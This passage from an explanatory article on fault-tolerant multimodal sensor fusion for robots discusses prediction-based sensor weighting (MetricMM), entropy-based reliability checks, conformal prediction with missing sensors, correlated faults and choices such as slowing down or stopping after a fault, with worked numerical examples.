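Other systems try to repair the features after detecting a fault. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026), which uses data from simulated industrial robots, sends only the features that fail its check through a correction block. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020) first identifies the corrupted sensor, then uses the others to infer what the combined features would have been without the fault. Training brings the features computed without one sensor closer to those computed with all of them. Neither method can correct a fault that it fails to detect.

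### Does the reading fit what should happen next?

When two sensors disagree, a prediction from the robot's previous state can help to show which one is wrong. Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Uncertainty*, weight sensors this way without estimating each one's uncertainty explicitly. Their method, MetricMM, works in four steps:

1. A separate encoder for each sensor turns its reading into an estimate of the robot's state.
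2. A transition model predicts the current state from the previous state and the last action.
3. Each sensor's estimate gets a weight of 1/(distance from the prediction + 0.00001).
4. The method divides the weights by their sum and averages the sensors' estimates.

Training arranges the states so that the distance between any two roughly reflects the number of actions needed to get from one to the other. It keeps consecutive states about one unit apart and pushes randomly chosen states away from each other. The encoders also all learn to give the same estimate at the same moment.

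Suppose the state is a single number and the model predicts 10. The colour camera gives 10.1, while faults make the depth camera give 14 and the point cloud 15. The weights are about 10, 0.25 and 0.2, so the combined estimate is 10.3, compared with 13.0 for a plain average. A majority vote would probably favour the two faulty sensors.

#### The tests

Reichlin and colleagues trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In six tasks, the agents used colour and depth images to move or balance bodies, including a hopper and a humanoid. In two others, a robot arm picked up or slid an object, with point clouds as a third input. The agents trained on clean data and were then tested with seven kinds of corruption: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, patches, puzzle, texture, failure and hallucination.

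At each step of the sliding task, two of the three sensors had a given probability of failing together. The table shows the average reward, where higher is better. α-MDF is a learned Bayesian filter that uses attention to weight the sensors.

| Chance of failure per step | MetricMM | Feature concatenation | α-MDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.26 | 7.01 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 5.95 | 4.01 | −0.48 |
| 75% | 4.55 | 0.06 | −0.67 |
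| 90% | 1.33 | −1.61 | −1.98 |
| 99% | −0.23 | −1.49 | −2.41 |

Each result averages five training runs, which varied a lot. At 75%, MetricMM's lead over concatenation is about three times the lead's standard error, but at 50% it is less than twice that error. MetricMM also did best when failures lasted 3 or 10 frames. With patches on two sensors in the pick-and-place task, α-MDF was slightly better at the 10% rate (2.20 compared with 1.91), but MetricMM was clearly better at 50% (1.43 compared with −1.04).

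These agents did not need training data from faulty sensors, whereas Alam's gate did. MetricMM can do without it because it compares each sensor with the prediction, which a gate that receives only the current features cannot do.

#### When the prediction is wrong

The method can fail when its prediction is wrong. Suppose an object slips, and its true state is 15 instead of the predicted 10. Two working sensors report 15, while a frozen camera still reports 10.1. The frozen camera gets most of the weight, and the combined estimate is 10.3. A stale image could therefore keep the robot from noticing the slip.

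The average also excludes the prediction, so if every sensor fails, the method combines only false estimates and starts the next prediction from the result. Reichlin and colleagues also assume that an action in a given state always has the same outcome. In a test with a pendulum that moved partly at random, performance fell as the randomness increased, although MetricMM still did better than concatenation.

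Training all the encoders to give the same estimate suits redundant sensors, such as colour and depth cameras that view the same scene, but is harder to apply to complementary sensors, such as a camera and a touch pad. All these tests were in simulation, so they don't show how well the method would work on a real robot, which has to deal with slipping objects and imperfect motors.

### Is the model confident?

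Another approach is to judge a sensor by how confident the model's prediction from it is. *Test-Time Adaptation for Tactile-Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that identify materials from touch and camera images. These models keep adjusting during use, without correct answers to learn from, so a bad reading can also damage the model.

The method uses two measures of reliability. One is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. The other is how far the model's confidence falls when the input is cut into pieces and shuffled. If confidence barely changes, the model was probably not using the object's shape. A small network uses both measures to weight vision and touch, and a filter excludes unreliable readings from the updates.

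Entropy can't reveal a bad sensor if that sensor makes the model confidently wrong. With two classes, a prediction that gives the wrong one a 99% probability has an entropy of only 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

The filter also sets its limits from the average and standard deviation of the current batch of readings. Suppose entropy normally averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 0.5. If a lasting fault raises the average to 0.9 with the same spread, the limit rises to 1.2 and the filter may accept nearly every faulty reading. The network that weights the sensors could still respond to the higher entropy.

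Ye and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 49.9% under severe corruption, but for classification rather than robot control.

### Sets of answers with a stated coverage

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, if new data resemble the data used to set it up. For a classifier, a basic version works like this:

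1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right class.
3. Sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new reading, output every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. The set might contain only "bottle" for a clear image, and both "bottle" and "can" for a dark one. A robot could look again when the set is larger.

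The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means roughly that the calibration examples and the new reading could have come in any order. Losing a sensor breaks this assumption if the calibration examples were all complete. Even if they include missing sensors in the right proportion, the sets can contain the right answer much less often for incomplete readings than they do overall. For example, if 90% of readings are complete and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, while the sets for the other 10% do so only 45% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

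Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, solves this by calculating a separate threshold for every combination of available sensors. The guarantee then applies within each combination:

probability that the set contains the right answer, given the available sensors ≥ 1 − α

α is the allowed error rate. The network also calculates how much evidence each sensor provides. A missing sensor provides none, so the system can show which absent sensor makes the answer uncertain. In tests on artificial data and three other datasets, the method kept to its target rate for every combination, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

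Setting a separate threshold for each combination of sensors takes more data. A robot with four sensors has 15 combinations with at least one sensor present. For a 99% guarantee, each combination needs at least 99 examples to get a usable threshold, or 1,485 in total. An engineer could create these examples by deleting sensor data from complete recordings, but real failures may not happen at random. If a camera tends to fail in heavy rain, the rain may also affect the remaining sensors in ways that the edited recordings don't capture.

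Moayedikia's guarantee covers known patterns of missing data but not false data, so a new fault can break it without changing the list of available sensors. A frozen camera, for example, still counts as present, so the system uses the threshold for clean, complete data. If the fault often makes the model confident in the wrong class, the prediction sets can stay small and leave out the correct class far more than 10% of the time.

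### False data that look normal

A frozen image can pass a distance check because its features are normal, an entropy check because it can produce a confident prediction, and a missing-data check because the sensor still counts as present. The toy gate misled by a falsely high reading had the same problem, because it had no independent way to check the camera.

A robot can sometimes make such a check by moving. If it turns its camera by 5 degrees and the image stays the same, the image is probably frozen. But some false data also change when the robot moves. For example, a camera that has shifted on its mount still produces changing images, but every object appears in the wrong direction. To detect this, the robot needs a known landmark or another sensor that can measure the same direction.

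### Faults that hit several sensors

Comparing sensors works best when they fail independently. Ye and colleagues assume that vision and touch don't change at the same time, and they describe simultaneous changes as rare. But sensors that share a power supply, a clock or a mount can fail together. Alam notes that underwater sonar suffers from echoes and noise, and these may occur while the camera is also degraded.

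Even a few shared causes can make sensors fail together much more often. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cable, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, which is 11 times as often. Shared faults can also make sensors agree on a wrong answer. If two cameras on the same bent bracket both show an object 5 cm too far left, their agreement makes the wrong position look more trustworthy.

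### What should the robot do next?

After detecting a fault, a robot can continue with the remaining sensors, slow down, stop or hand control to a person. The right choice depends on what it can still measure. Suppose a mobile robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 1 m/s². The distance it needs to stop from speed v is

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/2

If the robot can see 10 m ahead, it can travel at up to 4 m/s and still stop within that distance. If a fault reduces its sensing range to 2 m, it has to slow to about 1.6 m/s.

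Stopping isn't always safe. An underwater vehicle may drift into an obstacle, and an arm that stops while pressing on an object may keep pressing. Handing control to a person also takes time. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 m if the driver needs five seconds to take control, so the car must be able to drive safely for that long without the failed sensor.

The more time a false alarm wastes, the more evidence the robot should require before acting on one. If an unnecessary slowdown wastes one minute and an unnoticed fault leads to 99 minutes of repairs, the robot should slow down whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. In the Mahalanobis distance example, only 1.9% of flagged readings were faulty, but that would be enough to justify slowing down. If every false alarm instead required someone to spend 10 minutes walking over and restarting the robot, the threshold would rise to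 about 9%, and a single flagged reading would not be enough.

Reichlin and colleagues measured whether their agents kept earning rewards after a fault, which is a more practical test than recognition accuracy. Their method improves the agent's estimate of its state but has no rule for when to abandon a task. Testing such a rule would require counting damaged objects, unnecessary stops and failed handovers as well as completed tasks.
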